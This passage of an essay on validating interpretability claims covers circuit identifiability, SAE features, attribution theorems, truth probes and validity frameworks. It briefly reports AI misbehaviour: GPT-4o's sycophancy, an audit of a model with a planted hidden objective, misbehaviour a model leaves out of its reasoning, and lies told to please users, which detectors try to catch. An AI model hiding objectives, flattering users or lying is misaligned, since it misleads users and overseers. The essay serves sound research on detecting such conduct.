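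Failed steering doesn't necessarily show that a label is wrong, either. Like $h_1$ in the two-value example, a latent may be active on exactly the negated sentences and still be useless for steering because later layers take negation from elsewhere. This failure counts against the label only if it claims that the model uses the latent to process negation, rather than just that the latent detects it. Even then, the model might have a backup that hides the effect.

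Poor steering results may also come from flaws in the test. The vision study fixed a latent at a set value, showed the model a blank white image and asked it to describe the image in one word. It then compared that word with the latent's label, so a mislabelled latent with a strong effect could score as badly as one with no effect. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the language-model judge gave a zero to some responses that matched the label.

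### The case for starting from behaviour

Some researchers would rely much more on what models do. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss probes meant to find what a model believes. A probe that separates true statements from false ones may instead be detecting whether a statement is widely believed or accepted by experts, since these mostly coincide with the truth in the training examples.

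Friedman and Duede's main objection concerns the difference between believing something and accepting it for a practical purpose. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that the client is innocent but privately doubt it. Belief and acceptance both guide what the lawyer does and have to be fairly consistent, so a researcher using a probe could easily mistake one for the other. To tell them apart, an observer varies the situation. Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change, whereas acceptance can change with the stakes. For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the training, the prompts, the available tools and the earlier conversation.

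One argument comes from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish produce electric fields, and researchers first studied their brains using signals that covered the whole fish. They later watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produce much more local signals. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed, and they would not have known what to look for in the brain without observing behaviour.

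This is a strong argument against probing on a single dataset, but a weaker one against looking inside models. A researcher could vary the evidence and the stakes and check how the probe's output changes, which would add predictions to the nomological network for "belief". Friedman and Duede accept that mechanistic work has a place but doubt that it is the largest part of the answer.

Potts (2025), who works in the field, reaches a similar position in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He points out that when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, with no known help from circuit analysis. He would still invest in interpretability because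 he expects behavioural tests to start failing as situations become more adversarial.

The audit of a model with a planted hidden objective gives some support to that expectation, because the team that could only talk to the model failed even though it knew there was something to find.

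## Is there a single correct explanation for these methods to find?

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour, survive every intervention that researchers try, and still have rivals that do equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine it. A statistical model with parameters $\theta$ is identifiable if

$$P_\theta = P_{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \theta'$$

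where $P_\theta$ is the distribution of data that the parameters produce. The sport and finance example failed this condition, because three different splits between trait variance and method variance produced the same correlations.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to explanations of neural networks. Take a network $N$, a behaviour to explain, a set of candidate explanations $E$ and a fixed standard for judging them. The explanation is identifiable if the set

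$$V(N) = \{e \in E : e \text{ meets the standard for } N\}$$

has exactly one member. If it has many, two methods may agree only because they both prefer the same member.

### Three descriptions of two neurons

XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, $A$ and $B$, is 1. Suppose two neurons in an early layer compute $h_1 = A + 0.5B$ and $h_2 = 0.5A + B$, and later layers correctly compute XOR from these values.

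| $A$ | $B$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

To describe the neurons as logic gates, a researcher has to choose a cutoff above which each one counts as "on". With a cutoff of 0.25, $h_1$ is on when either input is 1, so it is an OR gate. With a cutoff of 1.25, $h_2$ is on only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate, and the network computes "OR but not AND". Swapping the cutoffs makes $h_1$ the AND gate and $h_2$ the OR gate. With a cutoff of 0.75 for both, the neurons are copies of $A$ and $B$. All three descriptions give the right output for every input.

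If several methods always happened to select low cutoffs for the first neuron and high ones for the second, they would all label $h_1$ an OR gate. Their agreement would be perfectly reliable, and none of them would be wrong by the standard they used, but the agreement would be evidence about how the methods select cutoffs, not about the network.

An intervention can distinguish between the descriptions. Suppose we give $h_1$ the value it has for the input $(1, 0)$ and $h_2$ the value it has for $(0, 1)$, so that both equal 1. If the neurons are copies of the inputs, the network should now output 0. If they are gates, OR is on and AND is off, so the network should output 1. Setting $h_1$ to 1.5 and $h_2$ to 1 then shows which neuron is OR and which is AND. But neither pair of values occurs when the network runs normally, and the network was never trained to respond to them in any particular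 way.

### How many explanations fit a small network?

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit in it. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to label the neurons in these 85 as logic gates consistently with their activations.

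Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. They required each match to hold under intervention, as in causal abstraction. Even by this stricter standard, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Two search methods that each picked one of the 85 circuits at random would agree about 1% of the time. If both picked the circuit with the fewest connections, and no circuits tied for fewest, they would always agree.

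As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, though the reduction stopped being significant after four gates.

Having several explanations is sometimes harmless. A network may contain two circuits that are each sufficient to compute XOR, and explanations of them conflict only if each is presented as the only way the network computes it. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because different algorithms passed the same causal test.

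It is less clear how far the result extends to language models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so the search again covered only a tiny network, attached to a bigger one. The researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why, which seems fair given the trend.

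### SAEs and canonical units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). Researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a list. Paulo and Belrose's comparison of random seeds had already counted against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity by changing the size of the dictionary.

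To test whether a smaller SAE was complete, they added latents to it one at a time from a larger SAE. If reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the new latent duplicated it. Latents that improved reconstruction usually had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE. In a comparison of GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents fell below that threshold. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar latent.

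A larger dictionary is more complete, but it may be less atomic. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, and needs two to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, and needs only one. Because training penalises active latents, it favours a single "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents, even if the model stores colour and shape separately. Two large SAEs might then both learn a "blue square" latent because they were trained with the same penalty.

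Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The smaller SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

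The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its parts don't add up to the original latents. It also has its own dictionary size and sparsity setting, so there is no reason to think its parts are atomic either. The experiment shows that the large SAE's latents often aren't basic units, but it doesn't show what the basic units are. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

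### What an attribution score leaves undetermined

One set of attribution scores also fits many different models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

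The question is whether such a score can tell a user how the output responds to changes in a feature near its present value. Suppose a bank's score depends only on income $x$, the applicant has $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Attribution at $x = 1$ | Effect of a small rise in income |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x$ | $1 - 0 = 1$ | The score rises |
| $f(x) = \min(2x, 1)$ | $1 - 0 = 1$ | Nothing |
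| $f(x) = \min(3x, 2 - x)$ | $1 - 0 = 1$ | The score falls |

When a model has a single feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$. This attribution is compatible with any behaviour of the model near 1. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, with at least part of the baseline outside the range of changes that the user cares about. And the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Then, for any two local behaviours that a user wants to tell apart and any rule for deciding from the attribution,

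$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Specificity is the lowest probability that the rule is right across all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same measure for models with the second. Deciding by coin toss also gives a specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1.

This is a worst case over all the models in the set, and a network trained on real data might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. (The features in the images were single pixels, which may be an unusually hard test.)

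A user who wants to know about very small changes can rely on the gradient, and for a linear model all these methods give the right answer. For larger changes, the user can run the model on changed inputs. If the output can't change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature, $n$ random queries within a distance $\delta$ will detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

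and will never report an effect that isn't there. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The cost rises steeply when features change together, to roughly 20,000 queries for ten features.

In Kane's terms, the theorem blocks the extrapolation from a correct score to a claim about what would happen if the applicant earned more. It doesn't show that integrated gradients miscalculates the score. The model still produces a definite output for a higher income, and the bank can find it by changing the income and running the model again.

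### Neurons or SAE directions?

Researchers who work with neurons avoid some of these choices, because the neurons come with the model and don't depend on a second random seed or a dictionary size. Neurons are also mathematically special because each one applies its own non-linear function to its total input, so rotating a layer of neurons would usually change the model's outputs. In the residual stream, a researcher could rotate the axes, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model with the same outputs (apart from some details of normalisation), so the model's behaviour doesn't single out one set of axes there.

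However, a fixed list of units can still be described in more than one way. In the XOR example, three sets of labels fitted the same neurons.

Much of the late-2026 dispute is about descriptions of this kind. Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures as neurons that grew from detecting one idea to detecting related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history makes it look like one thing, even though a count of the phrases that activate it suggests a mixture.

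Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs but only one if judged by its output. Transformer Circuits Thread's recent *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* starts from the opposing premise that each neuron contributes to several features, in a way that depends on the context.

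Tigges and colleagues offer evidence that depends less on how people count concepts. In one Qwen model, setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's description, a judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, most of which has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Telling passages that activate a neuron from similar ones that don't would be harder. The 92.2% figure also excludes a group of neurons that the model uses for every token. When inneratom-ai included them, the share of activations kept rose from about 8% to 18%.

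Practical tests haven't settled which side is right. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers had information that the neurons lacked, so their better detection is weak evidence about which units the model uses.

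More decisive evidence would come from experiments for which the two views predict different results:

| Experiment | Result that would favour neurons | Result that would favour SAE directions |
|---|---|---|
| Change one neuron by the same amount in contexts where it seems to mean different things | Later layers respond in the same way | The response depends on which other neurons are active |
| Write equally long descriptions of equal numbers of neurons and latents, and use them to predict the effects of new interventions | The neurons' descriptions predict better | The latents' descriptions predict better |
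| Retrain the language model from a new random seed | Neurons with the same jobs reappear | The same features reappear, spread over different combinations of neurons |

For the third experiment, researchers would have to train several SAEs on each model, or they might mistake differences between SAEs for differences between models. They would also need to define "the same job" before looking at the results.

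The answer may differ between parts of a model. Many SAEs describe the residual stream, which has no neurons to compare them with. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. If that is right, neurons would be the better construct for claims about what a layer computes, and SAE directions, or something like them, would be better for claims about what the residual stream carries.

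### Adding assumptions or settling for prediction

A realist about explanations thinks one of the rivals is correct and researchers should add data or assumptions until only one remains. In the XOR example, the two swaps supplied such data. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any component out. They doubt that simplicity will be enough to single out one explanation, because it didn't in their experiments and it would be odd to reject a completely different algorithm for using one extra neuron.

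An explanation can be false even if it is the only one left, so any assumption used to rule out the others needs its own evidence. In the sport and finance example, assuming that the methods' biases were uncorrelated left only one solution, which was wrong.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by how well it lets people predict and control the model, and accept that several may do this equally well. Two large laboratories have moved in this direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now prioritises work that could help with safety within about 18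 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Lindsey attributes the change to the needs of safety work, so it isn't evidence against the existence of a correct decomposition.

Whether the pragmatic answer is good enough depends on where the rival explanations differ. Physicists can describe a mechanical system with either Lagrange's or Hamilton's equations, whichever is easier, because the predictions are always identical. The three descriptions of the XOR neurons agree on every normal input but not on the swaps. Any of them will do for predicting the network's answers, but the choice matters to someone who plans to edit $h_1$ or expects the network to end up in states it never reached in training. A safety team will often be in that position, because it wants to know what a model would do in situations nobody has tested.

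### Disclosing the assumptions

Realists and pragmatists can both accept that readers should know which assumptions a claim depends on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow this rule from econometrics. They want a paper to state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

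Lin and Liu's main example of why "validation is not identification" is a well-known study of how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The study found a circuit by replacing activations and measuring the change in the output. They argue that the causal claim requires that the circuit contain every relevant pathway, that the replacements not activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive, and that the chosen measure capture the behaviour. Later work showed that the second assumption can fail for a related method. A large effect on the output can't test this assumption, because a dormant pathway could produce the same effect.

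Lin and Liu audited ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four didn't state any. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

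Their second audit covers 30 papers, and they report that none had such a section either. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section in the main text wouldn't appear, so the zero out of 30 adds almost nothing to the zero out of ten. Between 19 and 26 of the abstracts substituted a validation score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement strengthens their case, because clear disclosures would be easy to code. It could equally mean that their categories were vague, or that abstracts contain too little information to judge.

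The proposal doesn't depend on these numbers. A stronger objection, which they raise themselves, is that authors would paste the same list of assumptions into every paper. The best protection against that is the requirement to test at least one assumption, or to say what would refute it, because a standard paragraph can't include the result of an experiment.

### Is psychology a good model to follow?

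Psychologists still disagree about what their tests measure after more than a century, as Schimmack's and Borsboom's criticisms show. A sceptic could reasonably ask why interpretability researchers should borrow tools that psychologists haven't been able to use to settle this question in their own field.

Intelligence testing shows how deep the problem goes, and it is a problem of identifiability. Scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively. One explanation is a single general ability that affects them all. Another, the sampling model, has no general ability: each test draws on a random selection from a large number of small, independent abilities, and two tests correlate because their selections overlap. If test $i$ draws on a share $p_i$ of the abilities, and each ability counts equally, the expected correlation is

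$$r_{ij} = \sqrt{p_i\,p_j}$$

A single general factor with a loading of $\sqrt{p_i}$ on each test predicts the same correlations. For example, if every test uses half of the abilities, both explanations predict a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of tests. Testing more people would not help us choose between them.

This is a good reason not to treat a tidy correlation matrix as proof that a construct exists, in psychology or elsewhere, but a weaker reason to reject the tools. Campbell and Fiske's comparisons and the random-network test can show that a score doesn't support a claim, though neither can show that only one explanation is left. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations even though they had every weight of their networks, so reading the mechanism directly from the weights, the obvious alternative to borrowing from psychology, doesn't guarantee a single explanation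 either.

Defenders of the comparison can add that researchers can run experiments on networks that they can't run on people. If a language model's scores on many tests had a single common cause, removing it should lower all of them, whereas if the scores came from many small abilities, removing one should lower only the scores on tests that draw on it. But researchers must rely on an interpretability method to find the right component to remove.

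## What would a full validity argument for one claim look like?

Suppose a researcher claims that an SAE latent measures whether the model represents a statement as false. An auditor might want to use it to detect when the model writes something it represents as false. Kane would have the researcher write out every step from the latent's activations to that use, because each step can fail on its own.

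The researcher runs the model on short statements and records the latent's activation at the full stop, when the model has read the whole sentence. The AUROC is the probability that the latent activates more strongly on a random false statement than on a random true one, so 0.5 is chance level and 0 means that every true statement scores higher than every false one. The researcher sets the failure thresholds in advance and excludes the passages that suggested the label. All results in the last column are invented.

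| Link | Rival explanation | Cheapest test | Counts as failure | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations to a stable score | Incidental wording | Score 200 statements and a paraphrase of each | Correlation below 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Score to falsehood | Topic | Make each sentence true or false by swapping one name, with every name equally common in both | AUROC below 0.8 | 0.93 |
| | Negation words | Add "not" to the same sentences | AUROC below 0.8 on the negated ones | 0.90 |
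| | Sentence length | Add ten neutral words to true statements | AUROC above 0.6 for telling long from short | 0.56 |
| | The labelling model's habits | Have it label 100 random latents, using passages from the same sources | It calls more than 5 of them "false statements" | 2 |
| Falsehood to the model's use of it | The latent follows the facts, not the model's judgement | Score 150 statements that the model misjudges | It matches the model's judgement in under 65% | 79% |
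| | The model doesn't use the latent | Set it to zero and ask the model which statements are true | Effect no larger than for 95% of equally active random latents | Larger than for only 60% (fails) |
| Tested texts to new ones | It works only on simple facts | Score fiction, arithmetic and answers the model changed to please a user | AUROC below 0.8 on any of them | 0.84, 0.58 (fails), 0.55 (fails) |

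### Falsehood or something that accompanies it

The negation test can separate falsehood from two rivals at once:

| Statement | Falsehood latent | "Not" latent | Mismatch latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Off | Off | Off |
| Paris is in Australia. | On | Off | On |
| Paris is not in France. | On | On | Off |
| Paris is not in Australia. | Off | On | On |

A mismatch latent is active when the city is not in the country, whatever the sentence says about them. On the first two sentences, it behaves exactly like a falsehood latent.

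Probes have this problem. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on non-negated sentences about cities. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards, but on negated sentences the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, as a mismatch detector would. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds of sentence well. The claim about the latent therefore has to specify a layer, and a researcher who didn't test negated sentences could easily get it wrong.

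Other rival explanations are hard to think of in advance, so it helps to search for them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined latents that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. The researchers inserted a few of the words or phrases that activated each latent most, such as "wait", into ordinary text. This noticeably raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset, although some of the increases were small.

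They then had a language model write counterexamples for 248 of the remaining latents. Some were passages that contained no reasoning but activated the latent strongly, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that left it almost inactive. None of the 248 latents passed. The test is strict because the search could run for up to ten rounds and stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind, so even a latent that was right 95% of the time might fail. Running the same search on latents for simple concepts would show whether any latent can pass. For the falsehood latent, the researcher could use the search to find new rival explanations and then measure error rates on a fresh sample of sentences.

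Most published falsehood latents are at an earlier stage of validation. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) used the same 85 prompts to select its latents and to display them, and calls them "correlational candidates, not established semantic detectors". *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) combines many latents into one truth score. It shows the model a question with either the right or a wrong answer, which controls for topic, and asks whether the answer is correct. But it reads the latents just before the model replies "Yes" or "No", so the score may partly measure which word the model is about to produce. Asking whether the answer is *incorrect* would separate the answer's truth from the model's next word.

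### The model's judgement and its use

The claim is about what the model represents as false, which may differ from what is false. Statements that the model misjudges are therefore the most informative. In the invented results, the latent matches the model's judgement on 79% of them, so it isn't simply tracking whether statements are actually false.

The latent fails the next test because setting it to zero hardly changes the model's answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the information a network contains, the information it uses, and the particular job a component does. It also gives a reason not to conclude too much from one removal that has little effect. When neuroscientists briefly silenced a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both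 sides, it didn't recover before the mouse had to respond. Either side could maintain the plan and restore the other. The researcher could similarly remove several falsehood latents together before concluding that the model doesn't use them.

A positive result would need its own control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines three kinds of evidence that a model has access to an internal variable, and pairs each with a control for a different alternative explanation. All three looked positive at first but failed their controls. One control for the falsehood latent would be to check that removing it changes the model's judgements of truth but not its ability to name the capital of France.

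### New texts and the claim that survives

Real probes have also failed on new texts. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and fiction. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. In the other, it was told to play a dishonest person, so the researchers counted true statements as the lies. A probe that still tracked plain falsehood should have scored near 0 on the second kind, so these probes seem to have stopped tracking it there.

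A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the model did contain a general truth direction. But steering along a general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised its confidence in correct answers. The direction that generalises best may not be one that the model uses, and a single latent may not be able to satisfy both links.

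The invented tests support only the claim that, in this model and at this layer, the latent indicates whether the model would judge a short statement about facts or familiar fiction to be false, whether or not the statement contains the word "not". The tests don't show that the model uses the latent, and nobody should use it to check arithmetic or to detect when the model is telling users what they want to hear.

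### A loan model and a postcode

An attribution map needs a similar chain. Suppose a loan model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and a map gives one applicant's postcode −18 points, more than any other column. An analyst concludes that the model relied on postcode. (These numbers are invented too.)

The score may depend on which past customers supplied the replacement values. The analyst decides in advance that the check fails if postcode loses first place in more than two of 20 new samples of customers, then draws the samples and finds that postcode stays first in all of them.

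The next rival explanation is income, which varies with postcode. If the map replaces missing columns with values from customers who resemble the applicant, it can attribute to postcode an effect that comes from income. The simplest test is to replace only the postcode with each of 50 others and measure how much the score changes. The analyst sets 5 points as the smallest average change that would support the claim. The average change is 3 points, so the test does not support it.

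The claim about this applicant therefore fails, but the evidence supports a narrower one: "Postcode helps predict this model's score, largely because it is a guide to income. Changing this applicant's postcode alone would move the score by about 3 points." To see whether the effect is also small for other applicants, the analyst repeats the test on 500 of them and decides that a change above 15 points in more than 5% of cases would count as failure. The score changes by more than 15 points for 30 applicants, or 6%, so the analyst can't tell the bank that postcode hardly matters in general.

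The swap test makes the map almost unnecessary for this claim, because anyone who can run the loan model can change a postcode. Researchers can't directly set what a language model represents as false. The map is still useful for choosing which of several hundred columns to test. Neither method shows whether the model gets the same information from another column, such as distance to the nearest branch. To check this, the analyst would have to change all the location columns together.

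### The Mechanistic Validity framework

Mechanistic Validity offers a general scheme for judging such arguments. The website's main pages name no author, and its taxonomy page carries the date 16 May 2026. The framework is for claims that a component carries out a particular computation in a model, which usually means claims about circuits. It organises existing tests under five types of validity:

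- Construct validity: is the named thing a coherent concept?
- Measurement validity: is the instrument trustworthy?
- Internal validity: does the evidence show that the component does the job?
- External validity: does the result hold beyond the tested conditions?
- Interpretive validity: does the description go further than the evidence?

The framework gives no overall score. It gives a verdict, and the weakest type of validity limits how high that verdict can be. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* lists five levels:

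| Verdict | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined construct, a testable prediction and a measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the component matters more than removing a random one of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The component is also sufficient, and its effect is specific |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree |
| Validated (within scope) | Every part has a known function, and a new numerical prediction has come true |

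There are two further verdicts, "underdetermined" for evidence that fits several explanations and "disconfirmed" for evidence against the claim.

Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* states that no published paper in the field has reached "Validated", but *Verdicts* gives that rating to two results, the theory of superposition in toy models and an analysis of a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock). Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* explains why the second qualifies: researchers identified what each neuron contributes, correctly predicted a repeating pattern in the model's confidence, and found that the mechanism fails on multiplication. The pages are consistent if the statement that no paper has reached "Validated" refers to full-sized language models, where the highest-rated result, induction heads, is "Triangulated".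 The pages also disagree about whether "Triangulated" ranks above or below "Mechanistically supported". Because a grading scheme is also a measuring instrument, these inconsistencies are a reason to check whether two auditors would give the same claim the same verdict.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE latents rates them "Weak" on all five types of validity and places them between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive". It points out that the main evidence for a label is often circular, because the passages that activate a latent most both suggest the label and seem to confirm it. A latent labeled "deception" might instead respond to long sentences, or to formal language combined with negation. These ratings are for latents as a class, and the case study acknowledges that the best ones deserve a higher rating.

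### Which criteria suit attribution and concept extraction?

The hypothetical falsehood latent detects falsehoods well in simple texts, but it would be rated only "Proposed" because removing it barely affects the model. Removing a thermometer doesn't change a room's temperature either. Necessity and sufficiency are reasonable requirements for a claim that a component does a job, but a claim that a latent measures something doesn't need to meet them.

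For attribution methods, these two criteria can also be circular. For example, using a deletion test to evaluate occlusion is circular because both remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Requiring the same result in other model architectures makes little sense for a claim about one bank's decision.

Reliability applies to both kinds of method, but the researcher has to specify what should be reliable. The case study rates SAEs lower because retraining them produces different latents. This is evidence against calling the falsehood latent one of the model's basic units, but not against using it as a detector.

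Construct coverage, Criterion M6 in *Mechanistic Validity*, may be the most useful criterion for both. It requires researchers to state what an instrument is supposed to measure, what it actually measures and how the two differ. The postcode map is supposed to measure reliance on postcode, but it actually measures a share of the difference between this applicant's score and a baseline, which depends on how the method fills in missing values. Comparisons with a baseline also transfer well if the baseline goes through the same search.

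### Interpretability as evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a shorter list of three standards in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They argue that interpretability can be a way to evaluate models, alongside benchmarks, if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Developers could then use falsifiable claims to fix known faults, reproducible claims to detect bad reasoning behind good answers, and predictive claims to anticipate failures that nobody has seen. They rate SAEs, probes, attention and concept bottleneck models (which predict through expert-chosen concepts), and find that none meets all three standards. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and use no numerical thresholds.

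Lee and colleagues' main example resembles the postcode problem. A translation model turns "the doctor" into a masculine Spanish phrase, and one neuron determines the gender. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first reading suggests bias, but both are falsifiable and hold up on similar sentences. Lee and colleagues conclude that these two standards are necessary but not sufficient for acting on an explanation, and that predictions about different kinds of sentence are needed to choose between the readings. But elsewhere they define reproducibility to include holding up on unfamiliar inputs, so the boundary between the second and third standards is unclear.

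Their list would be easier to apply than Mechanistic Validity's roughly 27 criteria, but it depends heavily on which predictions a researcher chooses. A mismatch latent labelled "falsehood" would give correct predictions for thousands of affirmative sentences. To expose the wrong label, someone has to think of testing a negated sentence such as "Paris is not in Australia", and Cronbach and Meehl's network of predictions helps more with that. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* requires researchers to register their prediction before they generate the test data, and then to test it on models they haven't used before. This prevents them from choosing the prediction after seeing the answer, but doesn't help them decide which prediction to make.

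### Cost and stakes

The computation is often quick. Ma and colleagues needed about three hours on one GPU for each combination of model, layer and dataset, including the search for counterexamples. Writing balanced sentences and deciding what counts as falsehood will probably take longer.

Researchers can save time by starting with quick tests that are likely to refute the claim. Suppose the negation test takes one hour and has a 40% chance of ending the investigation, while a study of the latent's causal role takes 20 hours and has a 50% chance. Running the negation test first takes 13 hours on average (1 + 0.6 × 20), compared with 20.5 hours for the other order (20 + 0.5 × 1).

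Results near the threshold need more data. With 100 true and 100 false statements, an AUROC of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 0.04, which puts it clearly above the threshold of 0.80. An AUROC of 0.82 would need roughly 900 of each. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives a similar rule for circuits: halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the work needed to establish a claim. It also finds that one example is enough to show that some circuit of a given size works, but showing that no smaller one works requires ruling out every smaller circuit. Similarly, showing that this latent detects falsehood takes far less work than showing that no other latent does.

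A checklist can find gaps with little effort. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to compare an explanation with a list of requirements. In a toy example, this comparison revealed that a circuit study lacked tests with other random seeds. But this method can check only what a study reports, not whether the results are right.

How much evidence is enough depends on what someone plans to do with the claim:

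| Use of the falsehood latent | What the evidence has to support |
|---|---|
| Choosing passages for a researcher to read | A stable score |
| Estimating how many simple statements the model judges false | A stable score that tracks the model's judgement of falsehood |
| Editing the latent to change the model's judgements | All of the above, and the model's use of the latent |
| Warning that a deployed model is lying | A score that tracks the model's judgement even in deliberate lies, with few false alarms |

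The invented latent is good enough for the first two uses. The last use requires much better performance, though it doesn't require the model to use the latent. Suppose one reply in a thousand is a lie, and a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. Out of 100,000 replies, it would flag 90 lies and 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of the flagged replies would be lies.

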